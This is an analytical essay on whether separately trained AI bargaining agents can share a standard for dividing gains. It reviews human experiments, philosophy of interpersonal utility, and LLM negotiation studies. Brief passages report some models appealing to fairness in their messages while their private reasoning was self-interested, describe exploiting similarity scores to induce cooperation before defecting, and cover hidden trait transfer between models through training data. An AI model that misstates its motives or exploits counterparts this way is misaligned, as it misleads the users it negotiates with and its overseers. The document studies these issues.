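Bargainers don't use every quantity they can see as a standard of comparison. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, review an experiment in which the prizes were chips. Players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what the chips were worth, divided the lottery tickets about equally. Knowing the money values changed the agreements, although both kinds of information let the players make equivalent arguments. People seem to have brought a convention about money, but not about chips, into the laboratory.

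*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a larger test with 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. Both participants could see how many eggs each one's hens laid and what each would get without a deal. Across 12 versions of the problem, the most common agreement gave both sides equal earnings. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules predicted the agreements poorly. Results differed little between the cities.

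These agreements equalised people's final earnings rather than their gains from the deal. In one version, the first farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the second farmer's laid one. Without a deal, the first farmer would keep 90 hens and earn 180, and the second would keep 30 and earn 30. Equal gains would give them 200 and 50. Equal earnings would give them 100 each, which leaves the first farmer much worse off than with no deal. Yet more than half of the agreements in this version left at least one side worse off than with no deal.

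But equal earnings were rare when one side would have had to give up 62% or more of its no-deal payoff. Navarro and Veszteg found that the rule with the best overall fit splits earnings equally unless this would leave someone worse off than no deal, in which case that person gets exactly their no-deal payoff and the other side gets the rest. So an AI agent that learned from people might pick up a standard that differs from the egalitarian solution even on an agreed money scale.

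Roth and Schoumaker also showed that experience can teach people different ratios for the same problem. Players with a $40 prize repeatedly divided lottery tickets with players who had a $10 prize. For the first 15 rounds, two groups unknowingly played against a computer. The computer pushed for a 20–80 split, which gives equal expected winnings, in one group and a 50–50 split in the other. A control group played only against people. In the last ten rounds, everyone played against members of their own group and could see their opponents' recent behavior.

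When these players reached agreement, those with the $40 prize got an average of 27% of the tickets in the first group, 50% in the second and 43% in the control group. The differences showed no sign of shrinking over the ten rounds. Players expected others to stick to the ratio they had learned, and they repeatedly met people who did.

This is good evidence that a ratio can be a convention. The experiment also resembles the situation of separately trained agents, except that nobody in it bargained with someone from another group. Each group had only ten people, so the group averages are a rough guide.

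### Conventions among language models

Language models can also form conventions by interacting. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name. Whole populations settled on one name without central coordination. A population could favour one name even when its members individually showed no preference for it, and a committed minority could replace an established name with another.

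Agreeing on a name is much easier than agreeing on a ratio of gains. In the naming game, no agent loses if the group adopts a different name, so each can copy the name that seems most common. If a ratio of 3:2 replaces equal gains in the Meeting Game, Adam gets six more points and Eve gets four fewer, so Eve has a reason to reject the new ratio even if she can see that most others have accepted it.

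It is also harder to tell whether agents have agreed on a ratio than on a name, because agents that use different names find out immediately. Two agents that have both learned to "split the gain equally" may be using different scales, and a run of similar deals may not reveal it. Suppose every deal so far has divided tokens between jobs of equal value. Rules that equalized tokens, numbers of finished jobs or gains would all have led to the same division. The agents would discover which rule each had learned only when the jobs became unequal.

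An experiment on ratios would therefore need to change the problem after a convention had formed. Researchers could let agents settle on a division of one budget, then change the value of the jobs or rewrite one side's payoffs in different units. Agents that kept the same ratio of real gains would have learned a standard of comparison, while agents that kept the same number of tokens each would have learned a simpler rule, like the people who took 50 chips each.

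AI agents may also lack the habits that change human conventions. The egalitarian result in Hwang and colleagues' model requires agents to ask for more occasionally, and less often when they have more to lose. A developer could train an agent never to depart from a convention, or to ask for more at every opportunity. Developers would have a reason to train agents to ask readily, because in the model the group that does so ends up with more. Binmore's drift also requires agents to keep learning from each other, but an agent whose weights stay fixed after training can adjust only through its instructions or memory.

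### Writing the ratio into a protocol

Developers could write a convention into the protocol their agents use to exchange offers, rather than wait for one to emerge. The convention might require agents to measure each side's gain by what its user would pay for the deal, and to choose the deal that makes these gains as equal as possible. The protocol would also have to specify what counts as no deal and which kinds of deal it covers. The existing A2A protocol leaves all of this to the agents.

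A written rule of this kind is still a convention, since a developer has little reason to follow a protocol that other developers ignore. Binmore calls even laws "no more than particularly well-codified conventions". But writing the rule down lets agents use it the first time they meet. Roth and Schoumaker's players needed many rounds to learn what to expect, and an agent may deal with a particular supplier only once.

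A written rule also stays the same when bargaining power changes. Suppose a protocol fixes Adam's and Eve's gains at 3:2 and the eleventh location then opens. Adam gains 34.2 points under the protocol but might gain 44.4 by bargaining outside it. He will keep to the protocol only if he would lose more than the difference by leaving, for example because other agents would refuse to deal with him. Developers could revise the ratio at fixed intervals, but the argument over shares would then return with each revision, though not with each deal.

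They would have to settle the first ratio in the same way. This may be easier than settling individual deals, because a developer whose agents buy as often as they sell has little to gain from a rule that favours buyers. Agreeing is harder if the developers can predict who will benefit. For example, a developer whose agents mostly serve wealthy customers knows that equal gains in dollars will tend to favour the other side when the two sides cannot pay each other.

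Compliance is also harder to check under some conventions than others. Anyone with access to the logs can check whether two agents took equal numbers of tokens or which of them submitted its jobs first. But checking a ratio of gains requires knowing what each deal was worth to each user, and the agents have a reason to misreport this. Developers may therefore prefer a cruder rule that every agent can verify, even though it would sometimes give most of the gain to one side.

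## Whether common training gives agents the same standard

Agents that have never met could still share a convention if they all learned it from the same source. Language models from rival developers learn from human writing, which includes a great many contracts, quarrels and court rulings about who should get what. The argument that this gives them a common standard of comparison has four steps:

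- Developers train their models on largely the same human text, then adjust them using similar feedback about which answers are good.
- The text contains human norms about dividing things fairly.
- The models learn these norms well enough to act on them.
- Agents built on different developers' models therefore compare gains in the same way.

If all this is right, Nadia's and Viktor's agents could come from different companies and still agree on how many of her tests count as much as one of his experiments.

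The first step is only partly true. Every developer can use the public web, but each chooses its own raters, guidelines and reward criteria. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* treats OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as a varied sample because their data, objectives and later training differ.

The second step is true, but it may imply that agents learn many standards rather than one. If culture determines the standard of comparison, as Binmore thinks, text from many cultures contains many standards. It also contains rival rules for dividing gains. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes an early proposal by the philosopher David Gauthier, under which the parties minimise the largest concession, measuring each concession against what that party would ideally get. For two agents, this is equivalent to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which selects location 6 in the Meeting Game, while a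 utilitarian would select location 8. Two models could learn both rules from the same books and still favour different ones, depending on which answers their developers later rewarded.

### Preferences, knowledge and dispositions

Common training might give agents similar preferences, knowledge of human norms, or a disposition to apply the same ratio when they divide a gain, but only the disposition would settle how they divide it.

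Researchers can infer a model's preferences by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and then fitting a utility to each outcome. The fitted utilities imply exchange rates between outcomes. Suppose one developer's model is indifferent between finishing one experiment and finishing four tests, while another developer's model is indifferent between one experiment and six tests. Each rate compares outcomes within one model's preferences. Because each model's unit of utility is arbitrary, researchers cannot use either rate, or a correlation between the two models' utilities, however high, to weigh a gain to one model against a gain to the other.

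However, deployed agents usually bargain over what their users want. If both models, when judging as outsiders, would exchange four tests for one experiment, that rate is a standard of comparison between Nadia and Viktor. It plays the same role as empathetic preferences in Binmore's theory. So similar exchange rates could help, provided they concern the users' outcomes and each agent still applies them when working for one side.

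Small differences in these rates can matter. Suppose the agents want equal gains and value every experiment equally. If an experiment is worth four tests, the most equal efficient deal for the shared token budget is 31 tests and eight experiments. If it is worth six, the deal is 37 tests and six experiments. Two models with these rates would agree on much, including that an experiment is worth several tests, but the deals they chose would still differ by two experiments.

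It is easier to learn norms than to become disposed to follow them. A good negotiator knows many principles of fairness and can cite whichever one favours the client. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports similar behaviour in language models, which sometimes appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was self-interested. How often this happened depended on the developer and on whether the model was buying or selling. An agent's messages are therefore poor evidence of the standard it will apply.

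### Harsanyi's argument from common causes

Harsanyi made a related argument about people. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Answering requires comparing one friend's gain with another's. Harsanyi thinks this is possible because the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences. The utility of person *i* in position *A* is

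*U*ᵢ(*A*) = *V*(*A*, *R*ᵢ),

where *R*ᵢ lists whatever makes that person's tastes different from other people's, such as genes, education and life experience. The function *V* is the same for everyone. Anyone who knew it, and knew enough about each friend, could put all their gains on one scale.

Nobody knows *V*, so people rely on rough estimates. Harsanyi expects significant errors, especially about people from very different cultures, and concedes that some comparisons may be impossible. If a group claims to love an obscure form of abstract art that an outsider doesn't enjoy, the outsider may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But Harsanyi replies that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful.

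AI agents are an easier case than people in one respect. A developer can keep records of a model's data, training procedure and instructions, which correspond to *R*, and can repeat the training with something changed, which nobody can do with a person's childhood. According to the common-training argument, *R* is also much the same for every model, so there should be less to correct for.

The philosopher John Broome objects that knowing the causes of preferences would not provide a common scale, however complete the knowledge. In an example from Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, a person's preferences between comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, depend on their age, *t*. Two possible utility functions are

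*U*₁ = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

*U*₂ = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*.

At any given age *t*, the second formula is the first multiplied by 100/*t*, so both represent the same preferences at every age and the same effect of age on preferences. If two people, aged 25 and 50, each get ten times as much comfort as before, the first formula gives them gains of 0.25 and 0.5, using logarithms to base 10. The second gives each a gain of 1. We know exactly how age shapes preferences here, but not whether the older person gains twice as much as the younger one or the same amount.

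The example applies to AI agents if we replace age with training history. Even if we knew exactly how training produced each agent's preferences, that would not determine its unit of utility. Researchers could choose the first formula because its two coefficients always add up to one, but that would be another normalisation, with the same problems normalisation has elsewhere.

Harsanyi's defenders might instead ask people to rank whole lives, including the tastes and values that go with them. If everyone ranked them the same way, the shared ranking could serve as a standard. Broome doubts this. An academic may prefer an academic's life to a financial adviser's because it offers some chance of adding to knowledge, while an adviser may prefer the adviser's life, without either being irrational or badly informed. The academic knows that an adviser would care less about knowledge, but still judges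 both lives by an academic's values. A model that compares Nadia's gain with Viktor's would likewise use the values it acquired in training.

Broome is sure that people can compare each other's wellbeing, but thinks the comparisons need some basis other than preferences. The economist and philosopher Mongin finds that Harsanyi's causal approach can produce a formula that does not depend on who is judging if it starts from assessments of utility instead of preferences. For AI agents, this would mean starting with some of the comparisons that common training was supposed to explain.

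### Adler's critique of empathy

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) questions an earlier step in Harsanyi's method, in which the judge imagines having another person's circumstances and tastes. In Adler's example, Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. If the time of her birth is essential to who she is, she could not have been either of them, so she would be choosing between two impossibilities. She could treat the lives as fiction, but people may prefer a story about a dramatic life to one about a contented life without thinking the dramatic life is better.

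Adler's other main objection is that a judge may have a preference for reasons unrelated to anyone's wellbeing. Suppose five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. A strictly impartial judge might not care whether they were the poorest or the richest of the five, since the group would be the same either way. This indifference doesn't mean the poorest person is as well off as the richest.

The second objection is the more serious one for language models. They can easily write as if they were Nadia or Viktor, whether or not this counts as imagining being them. But if a developer's feedback rewards even-handedness, a model may learn to rate two users' outcomes as equally important regardless of how much each user gains. Several developers might reward the same habit, and their models would then give the same ratings without comparing the users' gains.

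Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy, which means caring about someone for their own sake. A sympathetic judge asks what is good for Cleopatra instead of what it would be like to be her. To compare her with Shakespeare, the judge has to decide directly who is better off. This avoids both objections, but it assumes the judge can already compare people. Adler sees no particular reason to expect all judges to agree, and builds comparisons from the views of many judges.

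Agents could do something similar by asking several developers' models to compare the users' gains, then using only the comparisons on which all the models agree. If the models' rates ranged from four to six tests per experiment, the deal with equal gains would have 31, 34 or 37 tests, depending on the rate. This would rule out the other three efficient deals even if the models didn't agree on a single scale. But if the models had all learned the same bias from the same text, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

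### Bargaining between different developers' models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides the most direct evidence on whether separately trained agents apply the same ratio. A buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity and total price of an order and had up to ten rounds to reach a deal. Both knew the production cost, the retail price and how quickly delay would reduce each side's payoff, but only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The table shows the buyer's average share of the profit.

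| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 66% | 79% | 91% |

The buyer's share of the profit ranged from 38% to 91% across the nine pairings, even though every pairing faced the same mix of conditions. If all three models had divided profits by one ratio, whether equal or tilted towards buyers, the share would have been about the same in every pairing. The buyer got 79% when Qwen sold to Gemini and 61% when Gemini sold to Qwen. All 1,440 negotiations between different developers' models ended in agreement, so models can reach a deal without sharing a standard.

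All nine models in the study did share a tendency to divide the profit more equally than the theoretical benchmark when each played against itself. When only the buyer was impatient, buyers got 40% of the profit on average, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. When only the seller was impatient, buyers got 71% on average, compared with about 91% in the benchmark.

This is some support for the common-training argument, since an even split of money is a familiar human norm. But agents that underused the information about patience would produce the same pattern. The experiment also can't show whether the differences between developers come from data, reward criteria, safety training, the guidelines given to raters, or something else.

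The results also don't show what each model considers fair. Two models might have the same idea of a fair price but differ in how hard they push for a better one. But for a company deploying an agent, the price the agent accepts matters more than the price it would recommend as an outsider.

Both sides' payoffs were in dollars, which also made a common standard easier to reach. If one agent's user wanted test results and the other's wanted experiments, the agents would have to find a common measure before they could try to split the gain evenly.

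### Reaching agreement without dividing evenly

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of deals. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 simulated transactions, including online purchases, taxi rides and flat rentals. Agents negotiate price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length, and some tasks have several competing buyers or sellers. Five models each played both sides.

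Most negotiations ended in a contract, and between 0.6% and 8.2% ran out of time. But the average contract lost between 33% and 43% of the greatest possible joint gain, depending on the model. At most 8.9% of any model's contracts were both close to efficient and reasonably balanced.

The test for balance was lenient. Liu and colleagues divided each side's gain by the greatest possible joint gain and required the product of the two results to be at least 0.2. A fully efficient deal that gave one side 72% of the gain and the other 28% would pass. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contracts, 21.2% were nearly efficient, but only 8.5% were both nearly efficient and balanced, so more than half of the nearly efficient contracts failed even this test.

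These results suggest that the agents do not reliably produce equal gains in money. They are weaker evidence about whether the agents aim for equal gains. Each agent's preferences were hidden from the other side, so two agents could both aim for equal gains and miss because each misjudged what the other was getting. The experimenters also chose the dollar scale used to compare gains. Because each model bargained only with itself, the benchmark provides no direct evidence about bargaining between agents from different developers.

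### When agents know what the other side wants

The experiments by Cosentino and colleagues partly remove the problem of hidden preferences. In each trial, a buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and in some conditions one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as both buyer and seller.

Cosentino and colleagues scored each agent from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. When neither side had the list, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45. When only the seller had it, the buyers' average rose to 0.72 and the sellers' fell to 0.40. Sellers used the list to offer buyers more of what they wanted, without getting enough in return.

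On this scale the second division looks quite unequal, but halving the buyers' units would make the averages nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.40. The agents never saw the experimenters' scale, so their failure to equalise gains on it shows little about their own standards.

The change between conditions is more informative, because no fixed change of units can explain it. The ratio of the two averages rose from about 1.5:1 to 1.8:1. Agents that applied one ratio throughout should not have divided the gain differently just because the seller learned more. The comparison isn't exact, because the share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%, and a ranked list is not enough to calculate the other side's gain.

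The strong influence of opening offers in these experiments also suggests that the agents were following something simpler than a standard of comparison. An agent trying to equalise gains would have had little reason to give the first price so much weight.

### Similar totals from different rules

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. In groups of three, 216 participants traded coloured chips, playing for real money. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar per chip. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then played from the same starting positions. So did Bayesian agents, which were programs written for this game. They estimated the other players' values from the trades those players accepted or refused,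 then proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for themselves.

In the version with three colours, people and GPT-4o achieved similar shares of the greatest possible total gain, 59% and 62%, but they proposed different trades. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, while the models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered. Other players often refused, but these agents still achieved the largest totals, between 74% and 80% across the versions of the game.

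People seem to have used the number of chips as their standard because everyone could see it. Roth and Malouf's participants did the same when they didn't know each other's values. But swapping equal numbers of chips doesn't guarantee equal gains. In one game, a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red chips at 10 cents swapped nine red for nine blue and gained $1.80. The other player's gain depended on values the first player couldn't see.

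GPT-4o presumably saw many descriptions of even exchanges in training, but it did not usually offer them. This is evidence that training on human text does not by itself produce human bargaining habits, though only for two old models in one game. Qian and colleagues also did not mix the three kinds of player. A model that offers five chips for one does well enough among equally generous players, but the experiment doesn't show how it would do against people or Bayesian agents.

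### Testing for a shared disposition

Researchers could separate the effect of a common standard from that of bargaining skill by asking models for a fair division before they negotiate. They could describe Nadia's and Viktor's jobs, without assigning points, to models from several developers and ask each model to choose among the six efficient deals. Each model would answer as an outsider, then as Nadia's agent, then as Viktor's.

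Agreement among the outsiders would show that the models make similar judgements. If the models also gave the same answers when representing either user, and kept to them in a real negotiation with another developer's model, that would be good evidence of a shared disposition. As in a test for conventions, the jobs would have to vary enough that dividing the gains equally and splitting the tokens equally led to different deals.

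Instructions might still override a disposition that passed this test. In the negotiations between different developers' models, the buyer's average share was 81% when the prompts described the buyer as patient and the seller as impatient, and 46% when the descriptions were swapped. Whoever deploys an agent chooses that description, which doesn't have to match how much the company would actually lose by waiting. Two companies could therefore start with models that had learned the same standard and, by changing a line in each prompt, deploy agents that no longer apply it.

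## What changes when agents share weights or data

Agents from different companies can have more in common than training on human text. Two companies may deploy the same model, fine-tune (further train) the same base model in different ways, or train one model on another's outputs. Each of these links affects a different part of the bargaining problem.

| Relationship | Same goals? | Same standard of comparison? | Can they predict each other? | Are their choices correlated? |
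|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model with different clients | No | Probably, if they answer the same question | Well, apart from private instructions | Strongly, if they face the same decision |
| Different fine-tunings of one base model | Depends on the fine-tuning | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| One model trained on another's outputs | Not necessarily | Some traits may carry over | As far as one has copied the other | As far as one has copied the other |
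| Models trained together | Depends on their rewards | With each other, but perhaps with nobody else | Well, but outsiders badly | Yes, through learned habits |
| No common lineage | No | Only through similar training or a convention | Roughly | Weakly |

### Copies of one model serving different clients

Suppose a buyer tells its copy of a model to pay as little as possible, and a seller tells its copy of the same model to charge as much as possible. Every dollar off the price is a gain for the buyer and a loss for the seller, so the copies face the same bargaining problem as two strangers would. Identical weights don't guarantee an even division. When Qwen3-Max played both sides in the price negotiations described earlier, the buyer took nearly all the profit.

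However, two copies of a model are likely to give the same answer when asked what ratio is fair. If they read the same neutral description of Nadia's and Viktor's jobs, they run the same calculation on the same input, and their answers differ only because language models choose words partly at random. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the agreement rate, the chance that two independent answers match. If a model answers "equal gains" 90% of the time and "3:2" the other 10%, two copies agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

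Ballestero and colleagues put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, to 16 models and 301 people. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were told they would succeed only if they matched a partner, or only if they differed from one. The table shows the average agreement rates.

| Pair | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
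| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies are good at finding the same answer without communicating, which would help them settle on one ratio. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement rates by only about two percentage points, so most of the agreement seems to come from shared tendencies rather than reasoning about being copies.

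Unlike naming a city, a negotiation sets one client's interests against another's. Each copy has different instructions, which may change what it considers fair. Ballestero and colleagues cite a bargaining study by Imas and colleagues, which found no evidence that AI-mediated interactions were more alike than human ones.

The copies could avoid this problem by sending a neutral description of the deal to a fresh copy that represents neither client. Each would have little reason to distrust the answer, since it would probably have given the same one itself. But they would first have to agree on the description, including how much each client stands to gain, which both clients have a reason to misstate.

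### Correlated choice

Copies can also reason about each other in a way that strangers cannot. Suppose two agents play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each chooses between taking one point and giving the other agent two points. If both take, each gets 1. If both give, each gets 2. But each agent gets one more point by taking than by giving, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will take.

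Suppose the agents are copies with the same instructions. An agent that decides to give has evidence that its copy, reasoning in the same way, will also give. An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the action with the best expected outcome given that it takes that action, so it would give.

Giving can be the better choice even if the copies don't match perfectly. Let *b* be the probability that the other agent follows the first agent's reasoning and makes the same choice, and suppose that it otherwise takes. Giving then has an expected payoff of 2*b* and taking has a payoff of 1, so giving is better if *b* is above 1/2. If the other agent instead does the opposite of the first whenever it doesn't follow the same reasoning, taking has an expected payoff of 1 + 2(1 − *b*), and giving is better only if *b* is above 3/4.

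Causal decision theorists object that an agent's choice may be evidence of what its copy will do, but doesn't cause the copy to do it. Whatever the copy does, the agent gets one more point by taking, so they think it should take even against a perfect copy. Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that copies that follow this advice get 1 point each, while copies that give get 2 each. Causal theorists can accept this and still say that each of the agents that got 2 would have got 3 by taking.

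The dispute matters less to a developer than to the agents, because a developer's choice of weights causes the behaviour of every copy. Even a developer who accepts causal decision theory could therefore have a reason to train copies to give to each other.

Treutlein applies this reasoning to agents that have to find a compromise without communicating. Each agent has a type, which describes its goals and circumstances, and beliefs about the types of the others. Suppose there are two types, and a compromise requires every agent to give up one point for its own type to produce two for the other. An agent believes that a share *p* of the other agents has the other type's goals. For each other agent, it then expects a gain of

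2*p* − (1 − *p*).

The first term is the agent's gain from agents of the other type that now help it, and the second is its loss from agents of its own type that now help it less. In a large group, the agent's own sacrifice barely affects the total. The compromise is worthwhile if *p* is above 1/3. If every agent has the same goals, *p* is zero and there is nothing to trade. Copies with different clients fit this model well, because they reason similarly but have different goals.

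Correlated choice still doesn't determine how to divide the gain. In what Treutlein calls a dependency equilibrium, each agent's action is the best available given what it indicates about the others' actions. He proves that any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium for everyone can be a dependency equilibrium. In the Meeting Game, both staying at home is an ordinary equilibrium, since neither Adam nor Eve can arrange a meeting alone. The theorem therefore allows all eight locations at which both gain. Treutlein suggests the Nash solution as a natural point for agents to converge on. Copies would find it easier to converge, even if they preferred a different rule, because they would probably both think of the same one.

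### Similarity as a signal

Most agents will not know whether they are dealing with an exact copy. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers agents that see only a number measuring how different their decision rules are. Each agent's owner chooses a threshold, and the agent gives if the number is at or below it. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

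Suppose giving is now worth three points to the other agent and both owners choose a threshold of 1. The gap is zero, so both agents always give. If one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent takes 20% of the time and gains 0.2 points on average. But the gap is now 0.1, so the other agent takes 10% of the time and the first agent loses 0.3 points on average. Neither owner gains by lowering its threshold.

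This arrangement also answers the causal objection, because lowering a threshold changes the number the other agent sees and so affects what that agent does. The other agent must be able to trust the number, so the owners may need a mediator to provide it.

The choice of measure can affect the division. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that, for any outcome that is better for each side than the worst the other could force on it, some measure of difference can support that outcome. In the version where giving provides two points, one such outcome has one agent always giving and the other giving only two-thirds of the time. Under stricter conditions on the measure, symmetric games of this type have only one efficient equilibrium, and it treats both sides equally. This result often won't apply to a buyer and a seller, because they have different options and payoffs.

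*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested how nine language models respond to a similarity score. The models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after seeing a score between 0% and 100%, with ten trials per decision. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The theoretical threshold for cooperation in this game is 50%, assuming that agents that don't match defect.

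Of the other modern models, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, in line with the causal objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. So even a true statement that two agents are identical will not make every model cooperate.

When the models did cooperate, they mostly justified it in their written reasoning as the best choice for themselves and rarely mentioned joint welfare. This is encouraging because the method doesn't require agents with different goals to care about each other. But we can learn little from the experiment about how such agents would choose a ratio, because the game has an obvious equal outcome that is good for both players.

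The models were also poor at judging whether a score meant anything. Of five models shown scores supposedly based on coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised them as noise. When models compared each other's reasoning directly, they often reported high similarity even when their answers differed widely. A dishonest company could exploit this by convincing another agent that the two are similar and then defecting.

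Similarity scores based on moral questions or personality tests led to about 72% of the gain available from full cooperation, while scores based on agreement on a difficult exam led to almost none. Agents that want to rely on similarity therefore have to agree on how to measure it, and comparing exam answers may reveal little about how an agent divides gains.

Similar reasoning can be a disadvantage when agents need to play different roles. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without communication, after telling each model that its partner was running the same model. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a perfect score in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna came close in some of the same types. But several smaller models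 scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions.

The game most like bargaining was a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. If two copies see mirror images of the same problem, they may both insist on their own favourite concert or both give way. They need something that distinguishes them, such as a shared coin toss or a rule that the buyer's preference comes first. Such a rule would itself be a way of dividing the gain.

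### Different fine-tunings of one base model

Fine-tuning can give models with the same base different goals and different standards. One company might reward its model for getting the lowest price, while another rewards its model for keeping suppliers happy. Both models would keep much of the base model's information about fairness, but they might differ in how readily they use it.

Each model could still use itself as a rough guide to the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that learn to predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, and use that knowledge of themselves to predict similar agents. This method would be least reliable for behavior that the fine-tuning changed, which may include how hard the other agent bargains.

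*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on partly similar models. The researchers tested all 276 pairs of 23 open models, including each model with itself, and measured how similarly the two models in a pair represent the same texts internally. In one game, the models had five rounds to divide a dollar. Each demanded an amount, and both got nothing if the demands totaled more than a dollar.

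Pairs of more similar models earned more. Moving from the bottom to the top of the similarity scale was associated with 14% to 30% higher earnings, depending on which texts the researchers used to measure similarity. The link remained after they accounted for how close the two models' demands were. However, these results are about how much each model earned, and a pair can avoid wasting money and still divide it unevenly.

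A shared family name doesn't reliably indicate that two models are similar. Pairs of models from the same family were usually more alike, but the least similar pair was two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Different sizes are not fine-tunings of the same base model, so this comparison doesn't show how much fine-tuning alone would matter.

### Models trained on another model's outputs

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up traits that are not visible in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes acquired the same preference, although the data contained no reference to the animal.

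Cloud and colleagues found no such effect between models that started training from different random weights. They argued that when two models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer can occur without a common start, but is usually much weaker. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. The table shows their results for small Pythia models trained on number sequences.

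| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of a model's weights, which is strong evidence against that explanation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models and found that they usually faded or held steady. So a trait that passes from one model to the next may still weaken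 over many generations.

A tendency to use a particular ratio might also spread this way, but a rule for comparing two users' gains is much more complex than a liking for an animal. Transfer is also strongest between copies, where it is least useful because they probably share a standard already. For unrelated models, training one on the other's completed deals is more promising because the ratio is visible in the data. The student would then have to learn how the teacher measured gains as well as how it divided the goods.

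The influence may also be stronger in one direction. Tang and colleagues found that some models were good teachers but poor students, and that swapping the roles could greatly change the size of the effect. If two companies exchange training data, one company's model might therefore adopt the habits of the other's, while the other model hardly changes.

### Models trained together

Agents that learn by playing with each other can develop conventions that fail with anyone else. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the 1-point levers. An agent from another training run has probably settled on a different one, so the two match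 about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would do much better if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out without prior agreement.

Hu and colleagues developed a training method, Other-Play, that leads agents to this choice. It randomly relabels parts of the game for each agent in ways that leave the rules unchanged. An agent cannot rely on its partner to prefer the third lever when the lever labelled third keeps changing, so it learns to use features that both can recognise.

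They tested the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and must help each other with a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random start and network design, and compared how agents did with their training partner (self-play) and with agents from other runs (cross-play).

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
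|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, plus practice at judging cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, plus practice at judging cards | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents played excellently with their own partners but were nearly useless with others. In one pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other agent took it to mean "play your second card".

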